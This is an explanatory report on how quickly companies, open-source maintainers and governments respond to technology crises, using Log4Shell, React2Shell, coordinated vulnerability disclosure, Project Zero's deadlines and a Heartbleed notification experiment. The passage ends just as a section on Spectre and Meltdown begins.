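# Company and government response times in technology crises, from Log4Shell to the withdrawal of AI models

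## What does it mean to respond faster in a technology crisis?

A technology crisis begins when a system that many people depend on fails, or when someone finds a way to use it for harm. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in a small logging component used in software worldwide. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines and hospitals. Crises involving AI models followed in 2025 and 2026. Usually, the company that made or runs the technology can change it, and a government can warn, order, intervene or legislate. Many people assume that companies respond within hours while governments take weeks or years. This assumption matters for AI because people who doubt that governments will act in time can take comfort in a developer's ability, in many cases, to switch off its own model.

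A software flaw is a mistake in a program that makes it misbehave or lets an outsider misuse it. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, but it protects only the systems that install it. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a patch. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on servers controlled by its developer or a partner, so users reach it over a network and never have a copy. An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall it.

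A company's options in an emergency depend on how it supplies its model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists revoking or restricting access to a model among the ways to limit harm, and gives the minor precedent of Google pausing Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. Google could do this because it controlled the service, but it could not have done the same with copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

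### Five stages of a response

An incident is an event in which a technology causes harm or is about to, and someone must act. The response has five stages. Detection ends when a person or organization able to act notices the problem, and decision ends when they commit to a course of action. Containment stops the harm from spreading, whether or not anyone repairs the damage. Responders must then apply the remedy to every system that needs it. Recovery returns the affected systems and people to normal.

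Security manuals divide the sequence differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, finalised a new guide to incident response in April 2025, after a draft that reduced the cycle to detect, respond and recover. The older guide, preserved in Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*, also named containment and eradication. Both suit a single organisation cleaning up its own network, but a crisis in a widely used product involves many organisations with different tasks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a business that has built an AI system into its work may have to disable an application and call the provider, while the target of an AI-enabled attack may need help with detection and with the police.

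When several parties are involved, the time taken to decide on a remedy should be measured separately from the time the remedy takes to spread. Sorensen (2015), who modelled public warnings of natural hazards, timed the decision to issue a warning separately from its dissemination and from the moment when people start to protect themselves. In software, the spread of the remedy is often the slow part. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, covers flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which ought to be the most urgent. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43.

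Detection can be slow too. In the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated during 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and learned of the break-in from outsiders in the rest. These cases all reached professional investigators, so they may not be typical of break-ins in general.

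A hypothetical case shows how a company can be faster at one stage of a crisis and a government at another. A firm sells controllers for the water pumps of 1,000 towns. At eight on Monday morning, a government security team sees strange commands reaching some of the pumps, and at noon it calls the firm. By two o'clock, while the government's lawyers are still discussing what it may do, the firm has switched off the remote-access service that carried the commands. That stops the attack but leaves the flaw in place. The firm publishes a patch on Tuesday, and by Friday 300 towns have installed it. The number stops rising there because the smaller towns have nobody to do the work. The next Monday, the government orders every water utility to install the patch within five days and sends engineers to help, which brings the total to 950. Restoring normal service takes three more weeks, and the towns'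 own staff do most of the repairs.

The government was faster to detect the problem, the company was faster to decide what to do and contain it, and the government was faster to spread the fix. The towns handled the recovery. Someone judging the response on Monday afternoon would call it a success for the company, but by the time most of the pumps had the patch, they would give the government much of the credit.

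Something similar happened in 2022 with Cyclops Blink, malware that had turned firewalls and routers into a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) under Russian control. The malware seems to have emerged as early as June 2019, according to the US Department of Justice. On the day officials published an advisory about it, WatchGuard, one of the affected manufacturers, released tools to find and remove it, but the company could not make its customers use them. Another manufacturer, ASUS, issued guidance later. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but most of the originally compromised ones were still infected in mid-March, and the department then disrupted the botnet with a court's permission.

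### Four kinds of government action

Governments also give advice, issue orders, run direct operations and make new rules, and some of these take much longer than others.

Advice and orders often come in the same announcement. When attackers were exploiting zero-days in Cisco security appliances, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to find their devices, check them for intruders, disconnect those that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade others. It could only urge everyone else to act, and such advice takes little time to issue because nobody is required to follow it.

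Governments can issue orders quickly when they already have the power to do so. After another CISA emergency directive on Cisco equipment, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for federal use, gave providers until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to finish the required steps and report back. In June, CISA (2026) issued a standing directive on how federal agencies must rank and fix flaws, which gives them three days to fix some of the most dangerous. Agencies can meet that deadline only if a patch or workaround exists, so quick orders like this still depend on earlier work by the manufacturer. The June directive also applies only to federal agencies.

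In a direct operation, officials do the work themselves. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the Department of Justice and the FBI used nine court warrants to delete PlugX, malware that China-backed hackers had used, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the owners. The operation took months, but it removed infections that the owners had left in place.

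Governments' reputation for slowness comes from how long they take to make new rules. On 15 March 2022, a US law began requiring CISA to write rules on reporting cyber incidents. Congress allowed two years for a proposed rule and another 18 months for a final one (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), so the law had gone more than four and a half years without a rule in force.

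Those years can't fairly be compared with the two days a company took to write a patch, because a patch deals with one flaw and a statute sets duties for every later incident. The reporting rule has been slow to make, but once it takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. A fairer test would compare the company's patch with an emergency order under existing powers, and the statute with something companies also do slowly, such as redesigning a product to remove a whole class of flaws.

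### A weak claim and a strong claim

The common belief about speed mixes two claims. The weak claim is that companies usually contain an incident first, which would make them the first line, meaning those who can contain an incident before anyone else. The strong claim is that company action makes a slow government response tolerable.

The weak claim is about what usually happens, so only a tally of cases can refute it. The tally would count against the claim if governments, customers or outside researchers had often stopped the harm before the company did, or if companies that could have acted had often denied the problem instead. The cases would have to come from a list that nobody compiled to support the claim, because companies have much more reason to publicise a quick fix than a slow one.

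Large collections of AI incidents were built for other purposes. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three public databases, each represented by one media article, and sorted the reported responses by type. They separate corrective and restrictive actions from legal and regulatory ones, and give denial its own category, reasoning that it can delay intervention by others and so prolong the harm. They did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether they helped. Their counts therefore show that corrective or restrictive actions and legal or regulatory ones are both common in press coverage, but not who contained the harm.

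The strong claim can be false even if the weak one is true. A serious case would count against it if harm continued after the company had done all it could, or reached places the company did not control, such as unpatched computers and downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Damage that became irreversible before anyone contained it would also count against it. So would evidence that companies moved quickly because they feared a regulator, since their speed would then depend partly on rules that a government had made slowly and in advance. A single case can weigh heavily against the strong claim if it is bad enough. Cyclops Blink is mild evidence against it, because the manufacturers' remedies left most of the devices infected. But the officials who stepped in already had the legal power to act, so the case does not show what would have happened if they had needed a new law.

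### How early a warning has to come

Forecasters care about all this because a forecast of harm has practical value only if someone can still act on it. Two quantities decide whether anyone can. Warning lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Response time runs from the usable warning until protection is in place where it is needed. The warning comes early enough if

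warning lead time ≥ detection + decision + containment + spread of the remedy.

The right-hand side is the response time, measured from the warning. Detection therefore counts here only as the delay until someone able to act notices that warning. Recovery has no term because it comes after protection is in place. Adding the stages assumes that each starts only when the previous one ends, so a responder who overlaps them will need less time than the sum.

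Suppose a researcher warns the pump manufacturer and the government that criminals will soon exploit a flaw in the controllers, and the attacks begin ten days later. The invented figures below are in days.

| Stage | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 |
| Decision | 1 | 20 |
| Containment | 3 | 5 |
| Spread of the remedy | 4 | 14 |
| Response time | 9 | 41 |

The company meets the condition with a day to spare (10 ≥ 9), but the government misses it by 31 days (10 < 41). The company's success depends heavily on the assumption that its customers install the patch in four days. With the real median of 43 days from Verizon's study, the company's total would be 48 days, longer than the government's 41. If the product were a hosted service that the company could fix centrally, spreading the fix would take almost no time and the total would drop to about five days.

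Planners of flood defences have reasoned like this for years. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, start from the point at which existing measures will no longer be good enough and count backwards through the time it takes to study, prepare and carry out the next ones. That gives the last moment for a decision, and the signal should arrive before it. (They call the period of preparation "lead time", so their term corresponds to response time here.)

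In software, the available lead time has been shrinking. The average gap between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. Because this is a mean, a few flaws that spies had quietly exploited for months could lower it considerably. Still, for any flaw with a negative gap, a defender who waits for the patch before responding is too late to prevent the first attacks, however quickly the patch spreads.

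Shortening the response or warning earlier can restore the balance, but earlier warnings tend to bring more false alarms. *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System* (Carsell, Pingel and Ford, 2004) attributes the extra time such a system provides to faster data collection, evaluation, notification and decision-making. *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (Dotson and Peters, 1990) tests a hypothetical alarm on 29 years of records from a Nebraska creek. The alarm went off whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passed a set level. At 200 cubic feet per second, it would have sounded 45 times for 16 real floods and given at least an hour's notice of ten of them. At about 350, seven in ten alarms would have been genuine, but only about half the floods would have come with at least 30 minutes' notice.

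Anyone who must act on warnings about AI faces the same trade-off. A developer that can restrict a hosted model in an afternoon can wait for fairly solid evidence, but a legislature that needs two years to act has to start while the evidence is still weak, and must expect more false alarms.

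## Who moved first on Log4Shell, and who finished the job?

Log4Shell is a hard test of the belief that companies respond quickly, because the people who wrote the fix could not install it on other people's computers. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the Board in early 2022 to study major cyber incidents, and appointed senior government officials and private-sector security experts as members.

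### How the flaw worked

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to log events such as failed logins. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while it wrote a log entry. If the entry contained a certain kind of instruction with an address, Log4j contacted that address, and an attacker who controlled the machine there could send back code for the victim's server to run. Programs routinely log what strangers send them, including usernames typed into login forms, so an attacker could take control of a server by submitting one line of text.

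Finding Log4j was harder than fixing it. Developers had built it into other packages, which others had then built into their products, so a company could depend on Log4j without having heard of it. Almost 7,000 open-source projects relied on it by mid-December 2021, and the maintainers had no list of users. Some organisations keep inventories of the components in their software, known as software bills of materials, for such cases, but none of those that spoke to the Board had found vulnerable copies of Log4j that way.

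The flaw had also gone unreported for years. Two researchers showed at a security conference in 2016 how attackers could use lookups of this type to run their own code. The Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have spotted the problem when the feature was added in 2013, but the volunteers who ran the project didn't have one.

### From the first email to the fourth patch

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. The engineer described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and attached a demonstration. Log4j's volunteer maintainers were reviewing a fix by 29 November, added it to the source code on 5 December and tagged a trial version a day later. They worked in public, as open-source projects often do, so anyone watching could see what they were repairing.

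On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, had posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit there. The firm may have worked out the flaw from the trial version, though the Board could not confirm this. Reports of attacks were appearing on Twitter, and Apache brought its release forward to 10 December.

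One technology company later found signs of exploitation from 1 December, and thought they were probably from someone testing the engineer's demonstration. The Board found no other evidence that anyone had used the flaw before 9 December. Another company saw a jump in scanning less than two hours after the flaw became public, and five days later Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was counting 400 attempted attacks per second.

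The Board's dates give the following sequence.

| Date | Maintainers and companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw to Apache | |
| 5–6 December | Volunteers add a fix and tag a trial version | |
| 9 December | Exploit details appear on WeChat | |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0 | CISA and Germany's BSI issue alerts |
| 11 December | Google offers cloud customers a ready-made firewall rule | CISA's director issues a national statement |
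| 13 December | Alibaba informs China's industry ministry | CISA opens a guidance site and a list of affected products |
| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 fixes another flaw | |
| 17 December | | CISA orders federal civilian agencies to act within two weeks |
| 18 December | Version 2.17.0 fixes another flaw | |
| 22 December | | Media report that China's ministry has penalised Alibaba |
| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 fixes another flaw | |
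| 4 January 2022 | | The US Federal Trade Commission threatens legal action against careless companies |
| 11 July 2022 | | The Board publishes its review |

Apache took 16 days from the private report to the first patch. Governments issued their first alerts a day after the flaw became public, but comparing the two times is unfair because governments had an easier job. CISA mainly told people to install Apache's new version or use a workaround, advice that a government could hardly have written before the new version existed.

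The extra patches prolonged the work for everyone. Publicity drew more researchers to the code, and they soon found other flaws. Version 2.16.0 closed another way of running hostile code, 2.17.0 fixed a flaw that let attackers crash programs, and 2.17.1 blocked an attack that required access to Log4j's configuration file. An organisation that had patched on the first day had to update three more times in 18 days to stay current.

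### What governments added

CISA issued its order to federal agencies on 17 December, eight days after disclosure, with a two-week limit that expired by the end of the month. Other governments also acted to protect their own computers. Quebec, for example, took public websites offline while it checked them for the flaw.

Some of the most useful government work was collecting and sharing information, rather than issuing orders or warnings. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so CISA started one on 13 December with help from an independent researcher and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, and outside researchers kept adding to it. Companies in a new partnership with CISA gave the agency 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them. Israel's cyber directorate combined its own scans with data from internet providers, and credited its fairly quick repairs to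 the staff it had assigned to critical infrastructure.

On 4 January the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned that it would use its full legal authority against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j. The Board received anecdotal reports that the warning led worried organisations to do a good deal of repair work. If so, companies moved quickly partly because they feared a regulator, which counts against the strong claim that they can make up for slow governments. The evidence is thin, though, and nobody measured the effect.

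China's government may have slowed responses to future flaws. Alibaba told the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about the flaw on 13 December, 19 days after its engineer had told Apache. From 22 December, Western and Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats because the company had been slow to report. China requires companies to tell the ministry promptly about flaws in their own products. The Board approached China's ambassador in Washington and received a statement that praised Alibaba for finding the flaw but did not mention a penalty. An embassy official would not take further questions, so the Board could not verify why the ministry had acted.

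Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, said the world had benefited from the engineer's decision to go to Apache, CBS News reported. The Board worried that the reported penalty would discourage other researchers from doing the same. When a researcher hesitates, everybody gets the patch later, and a government alert cannot make up the lost time.

### Three groups inside "industry"

The first patch came from Log4j's maintainers, who were volunteers working for a non-profit. People who do such work often have full-time jobs elsewhere, and the maintainers controlled only the code. Log4Shell therefore supports the weak claim, that companies usually contain an incident first, only if "companies" includes these volunteers.

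Large cloud and security firms could filter out some attacks before their customers had patched anything, because the customers' traffic passed through their systems. Google had a firewall rule ready on 11 December, a day after the first patch, and Microsoft published guidance the same day. These measures came closer to containment than anything else in the first days. The Board found such stopgaps helpful in the short term, but they did not fix the flaw, and later guidance replaced some of them.

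Ordinary companies did most of the remaining work. They had to find Log4j, ask their suppliers about products they could not inspect, test the new version and install it. Where a supplier had no patch ready, they could block traffic, delete the faulty part of the code or unplug the machine. The companies that coped best already knew what software they had. Many others started late. *One in 10 Assets Assessed Are Vulnerable to Log4Shell*, an early count by the vulnerability-scanning company Tenable, found that 30% of organisations had not begun to look.

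### How far the patches spread

Several security companies measured progress using data from their own products. For *Log4Shell 10 days later* (2021), the cloud security firm Wiz analysed more than 200 corporate cloud environments with the accountancy firm EY. Wiz did not count machines on companies' own premises. On average, organisations had patched 30% of their vulnerable cloud resources after six days and 45% after ten. Financial firms averaged 50% and manufacturers 34%. More than two months after disclosure, Qualys (2022), a scanning company, found that 30% of Log4j instances were still vulnerable.

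The best figures for the first year come from Tenable (2022), which drew on more than 500 million tests. Between December 2021 and 1 October 2022, the share of devices and programs with the flaw fell from 10% to 2.5%, but 72% of organisations still had it somewhere. The second figure is so much higher because an organisation with 10,000 machines counts as vulnerable if it has missed one, which may be all an attacker needs. Among government bodies, 30% had removed the flaw completely, compared with 28% of all organisations and 45% of engineering firms.

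Tenable also found that 29% of the assets still vulnerable had once been free of the flaw. It typically came back when an organisation added new machines or software containing an old version of Log4j. This helps explain why the Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability". The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

More recent figures count downloads. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 from Maven Central, the main public library of Java components. About 13% of them, or 40 million, were of vulnerable versions. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the newest count, in which 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads were vulnerable. That is 10.3%, compared with nearly 12% for 2026 as a whole and more than 99% at the time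 of disclosure. Downloads are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could break into, since automated tools may fetch the same file repeatedly. But they do show that people are still building software with a version that has had a safe replacement for five years.

### The damage and the cost

The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used Log4j, and found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It cautioned, however, that no authoritative source tracked exploitation, many organisations did not record it, and most victims had no duty to report it. One security company investigated several cases of ransomware between January and March 2022 that began with Log4j, and others saw state-backed hackers exploiting the flaw. IBM later described how Iranian attackers entered a network through an unpatched server, installed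 cryptocurrency-mining software and moved on to the machine that controlled the network's accounts.

It is hard to say how much harm the fast response prevented. Quick patches and firewall rules may have protected many organisations, but attackers may also have found the flaw less useful than experts feared, or done damage that nobody recorded.

One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, equivalent to about 16 people working full time for a year. The Board gives no total for the whole government. Across many organisations, the response delayed other important work, including fixing other flaws, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

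No one has finished the job. The volunteer maintainers completed their part about five weeks after the first email, when they released the last of four patches. Patching the affected systems took longer because it was up to thousands of separate organisations, and neither the maintainers nor CISA had the power to do it for them.

### React2Shell on the same clocks

In December 2025 another flaw, React2Shell, received the highest possible severity score, as Log4Shell had. It affected React Server Components, part of a free website-building toolkit that began at Facebook. An attacker could run code on a server without logging in, by sending it a specially written web request.

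React's makers moved much faster this time. According to the timeline in React (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November through Meta's scheme for rewarding people who find security problems. Meta's security staff confirmed it the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team then worked with hosting companies, which put temporary protections in place, and published the patch on 3 December. Some websites were therefore partly protected before the public knew of the flaw, although React told their owners to patch anyway.

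Attackers still began scanning and attempting attacks within hours of disclosure, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) estimates that a working exploit became public after about 30 hours. By 10 December, attackers had breached more than 50 organisations, according to findings from the security company Palo Alto Networks reported in The Record's *Federal agencies now only have one more day to patch React2Shell bug*. Japan's national response centre, JPCERT/CC, handled a case in which several groups attacked through the flaw within a short time and someone defaced the victim's website (*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, 2026).

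Defending at this speed had drawbacks. Cloudflare caused a 25-minute outage of its own service while adding protections, according to SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA's KEV list*. On 11 December, React told everyone who had patched to patch again, because researchers probing the first fix had found two more flaws. These could let an attacker crash a server or expose source code, but not take control.

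CISA added React2Shell to its list of exploited flaws at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 5 December, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) by the security company Rapid7. That was less than 18 hours after Rapid7 confirmed that a working exploit was public. CISA first gave federal agencies until 26 December to patch, then changed the deadline to 12 December. ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) attributes the change to a rapid rise in attacks.

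| Interval | Log4Shell | React2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to first patch | 16 days | 4 days |
| Public disclosure to first patch | 1 day | Same day |
| Public disclosure to widespread scanning | Under 2 hours | Within hours |
| Public disclosure to CISA's listing | 1 day | 2 days |
| Public disclosure to federal deadline | Up to 22 days | 9 days, cut from 23 |
| First patch to next security patch | 4 days | 8 days |
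| Share patched after about ten days | 45% of vulnerable cloud resources | About half of exposed systems |

The last figure for React2Shell is the least reliable. It is a Wiz estimate, reported secondhand by the news aggregator Particle.news in *React2Shell Attacks Intensify as React Issues Second Round of Emergency Patches*, and it covers only systems reachable from the internet. Owners ought to fix those systems first, so the similar percentages may make the later response look better than it was.

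Meta's paid staff probably explain much of the difference in the time to a first patch, as does secrecy. The React flaw stayed secret until a fix was ready, whereas Log4j's volunteers had repaired their code in public. Two cases are too few to show that software makers in general have become faster. CISA set a much tighter deadline in 2025, but it took its first public step no faster than in 2021, when it acted within a day.

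The third case is Java4Shell, a flaw in Java itself, from November 2026. Its details leaked before the agreed date, as had happened a month earlier with a flaw in the programming language PHP that the same research firm was handling, according to Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*. CISA's alert and the advisory from the makers of the free version of Java are both dated 17 November, and The Hacker News' *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Flaw* (2026) reported a day later that patches were out. Attackers were trying to exploit the flaw by 19 November, although Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, knew of no confirmed success. Once a patch is out, CISA can therefore hardly issue its first warning any faster.

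Organisations that install patches have more room to improve, and some have done so. Sonatype's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line* follows the same group of business applications from June 2022 to June 2026. The median age of their unresolved flaws fell by more than half between January 2024 and May 2026, and when teams did fix a flaw, they did so within a day more than half the time. Verizon, by contrast, found that full fixes are taking longer. The difference may arise because Sonatype, which sells software for managing such flaws, studied its own customers, who are probably better equipped than most, and because its one-day figure leaves out every flaw that nobody fixed. Even in this group, nearly half of the serious flaws from the earliest batches Sonatype tracked were still open after more than a year. Sonatype attributes this to the workload outgrowing the gains in speed, as new security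 advisories were arriving about four times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

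## How does coordinated disclosure set the pace of repairs?

React2Shell stayed secret until a patch was ready because the people who knew about it followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under this procedure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, known as the vendor, and publishes it after a patch comes out or a deadline passes. The procedure largely determines how long the vendor has to fix the flaw before it becomes public. It also determines who else is told in advance, and governments often are not.

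### From private report to public record

Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, described the steps of coordinated disclosure to a US Senate committee. Manion worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled tens of thousands of disclosures. A researcher reports a flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. While the vendor writes and tests a patch, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. The vendor then releases the patch and an advisory telling users what to install.

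Each flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that vendors, scanning tools and government alerts all use the same name for it. In the sequence CERT/CC describes, the CVE record goes out at about the same time as the advisory. NIST then adds its own entry to the National Vulnerability Database, which it runs. Many security teams rely on these entries to decide which flaws to fix first.

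Manion called disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem". Disclosure gets much harder when the flaw is in a component that other companies have built into their products, because each of them may need to release its own patch. Vendors that are ready early want to publish, but publishing exposes the customers of vendors that are not ready.

### Why vendors work to a deadline

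A vendor has little reason to hurry while a flaw is secret. Its customers cannot see the delay, its engineers have other work, and if attackers find the flaw before it is patched, most of the harm falls on the customers. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor because, if it misses the deadline, the person who reported the flaw will publish it, and the vendor will have to explain to its customers why it hadn't fixed a flaw it had known about for months.

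A threat to publish an unpatched flaw works only if the vendor believes it. Publishing would endanger the same users the researcher wants to protect, so the vendor might expect the researcher to back down. Researchers can make the threat credible by announcing a fixed rule and applying it to every vendor.

In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a rule that it would publish every flaw within 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 45 days, but CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if, for example, the repair requires changing an established technical standard.

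The best-known disclosure deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For more than a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now follows these rules.

| Situation | Time to release a patch | When Project Zero publishes the details |
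|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Vendor commits to a patch soon after the deadline | Up to 14 more days | By day 120 |
| No patch in sight | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with 3 days' grace | 30 days after the patch, if it arrives in time |

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows 30 days after a patch for users to install it. The same interval applies to flaws that attackers are already using.

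Project Zero has mostly enforced its disclosure deadlines. By July 2025 it had published 95 unpatched flaws out of 2,131, and it lists only ten cases in which Google extended a deadline. A vendor that asks for an exception can therefore expect a refusal.

Critics object that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The team replies that it usually reveals only one of several parts an attack needs, and that anybody skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. This defence depends on how much skill it takes to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

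The threat of disclosure also depends on researchers being free to publish. In July 2026 a US federal judge ordered a security firm to take down published research on breaking into iPhones, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure law. Magnet, the forensics company that sued, said the work drew on its trade secrets, while the security firm said its research was independent. The usual legal protections for security researchers cover claims under anti-hacking laws but not claims like Magnet's. Apple did not bring the case, but a vendor that could cite a contract might try the same argument.

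### What the record shows about vendors' speed

Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, published the team's figures for flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. Of the flaws they fixed, vendors fixed 84% within 90 days and another 10% in the grace period. The average time to a fix fell each year.

| Vendor | Average days to fix, 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
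| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| All | 67 | 54 | 52 |

The overall fall in repair times was uneven across vendors. If every row had kept its 2019 share of the flaws, about two-thirds of the improvement would have come from "Others", a changing mix of vendors that accounted for only 14 flaws in 2021. Schoen warned that the fall in that row might reflect a change in what the team chose to examine. Microsoft's and Apple's times fell by about a tenth, and Google's rose slightly.

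The figures also have no comparison group, since every flaw in them had a deadline. Project Zero says that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, but other things changed in those years too. The differences between vendors are more persuasive evidence that deadlines speed up some repairs. Linux developers took 25 days on average and can hardly have needed the deadline. Microsoft averaged 83 days and used nearly half of all the grace periods, as one would expect if the deadline made it finish. Schoen attributed this partly to Microsoft's monthly patch schedule.

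Some of the gain in speed may come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline. When a vendor moves one flaw up the queue without hiring anyone, others wait longer.

Writing a patch often takes less time than getting it to users. Some web browsers are developed in public, so outsiders can see when a repair enters the code and when it reaches users. Repairs to Google's Chrome took about five days on average to enter the code and almost 25 more to reach users. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, repairs took about 12 days to enter the code and another 61 to reach users. During those 61 days, anyone could read the repaired code and work out the flaw. Log4j's maintainers faced the same exposure for a few days in 2021.

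Patches can also stall between companies. A chipmaker may fix its driver months before phone makers add the new version to their products, and phone owners have nothing to install until then. Willis (2025) called this the "upstream patch gap" when announcing a change to Project Zero's rules. Since 29 July 2025, the team has announced within about a week of each report which vendor received it, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out. Phone makers can then ask their suppliers what is coming. The announcements contain no technical details, and Willis argued that they would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. Google began the change as a trial, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still listing new cases in November 2026, including three reports sent to Apple on 30 October with deadlines on 28 January 2027.

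### Heartbleed and the value of a direct message

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor, but nobody sets a deadline for the people who have to install the patch. The best evidence on how to get them to install patches faster comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The flaw let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

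The embargo on Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went badly. A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. A Finnish firm, Codenomicon, found it independently on 2 April and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. With two groups now aware of the flaw, OpenSSL hurried out a patch on 7 April. Cloudflare and Facebook had received advance notice, but Ubuntu and Cisco had not and had to start work on the day attackers found out. The flaw had been in released software for two years before two teams found it within two weeks of each other, which supports Project Zero's view that someone else may find a flaw while it is still being kept secret.

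In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet to track what happened after the Heartbleed bug was disclosed. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had patched within 24 hours. The researchers first saw an attack attempt 21 and a half hours after disclosure. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and after almost two months 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable.

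Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers ran an experiment on operators whose machines were still vulnerable. They looked up email contacts for the operators of about 150,000 of these machines and divided the contacts at random into two groups. The first group received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a guide to repairing them. The second group wasn't emailed until 7 May, so it served as a control group for nine days.

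| Contacts that had begun patching | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The emails raised the share of contacts that had begun patching by 47% after eight days. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Project Zero's averages. However, a contact counted as patching if it had fixed a single machine, so the figures are a poor measure of how many machines became safe. Both groups later reached about 57%, but by then both had received the email, so nobody knows whether the second group would have caught up without it.

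All 17 operators who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it, so ignorance does not seem to have been the main obstacle. They most often said that they did not control the machines that were still vulnerable or that their own scans must have missed them. A list of specific addresses probably helped because operators could not learn from news coverage which of their machines still needed repair. Governments are well placed to send such lists, though in this case university researchers did it with a scanner and publicly available email addresses.

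### Spectre and Meltdown: seven months without the government

Heartbleed's embargo lasted about two weeks, while the embargo for Spectre and Meltdown lasted 216 days. The longer embargo shows how governments are at a disadvantage when companies coordinate among themselves.

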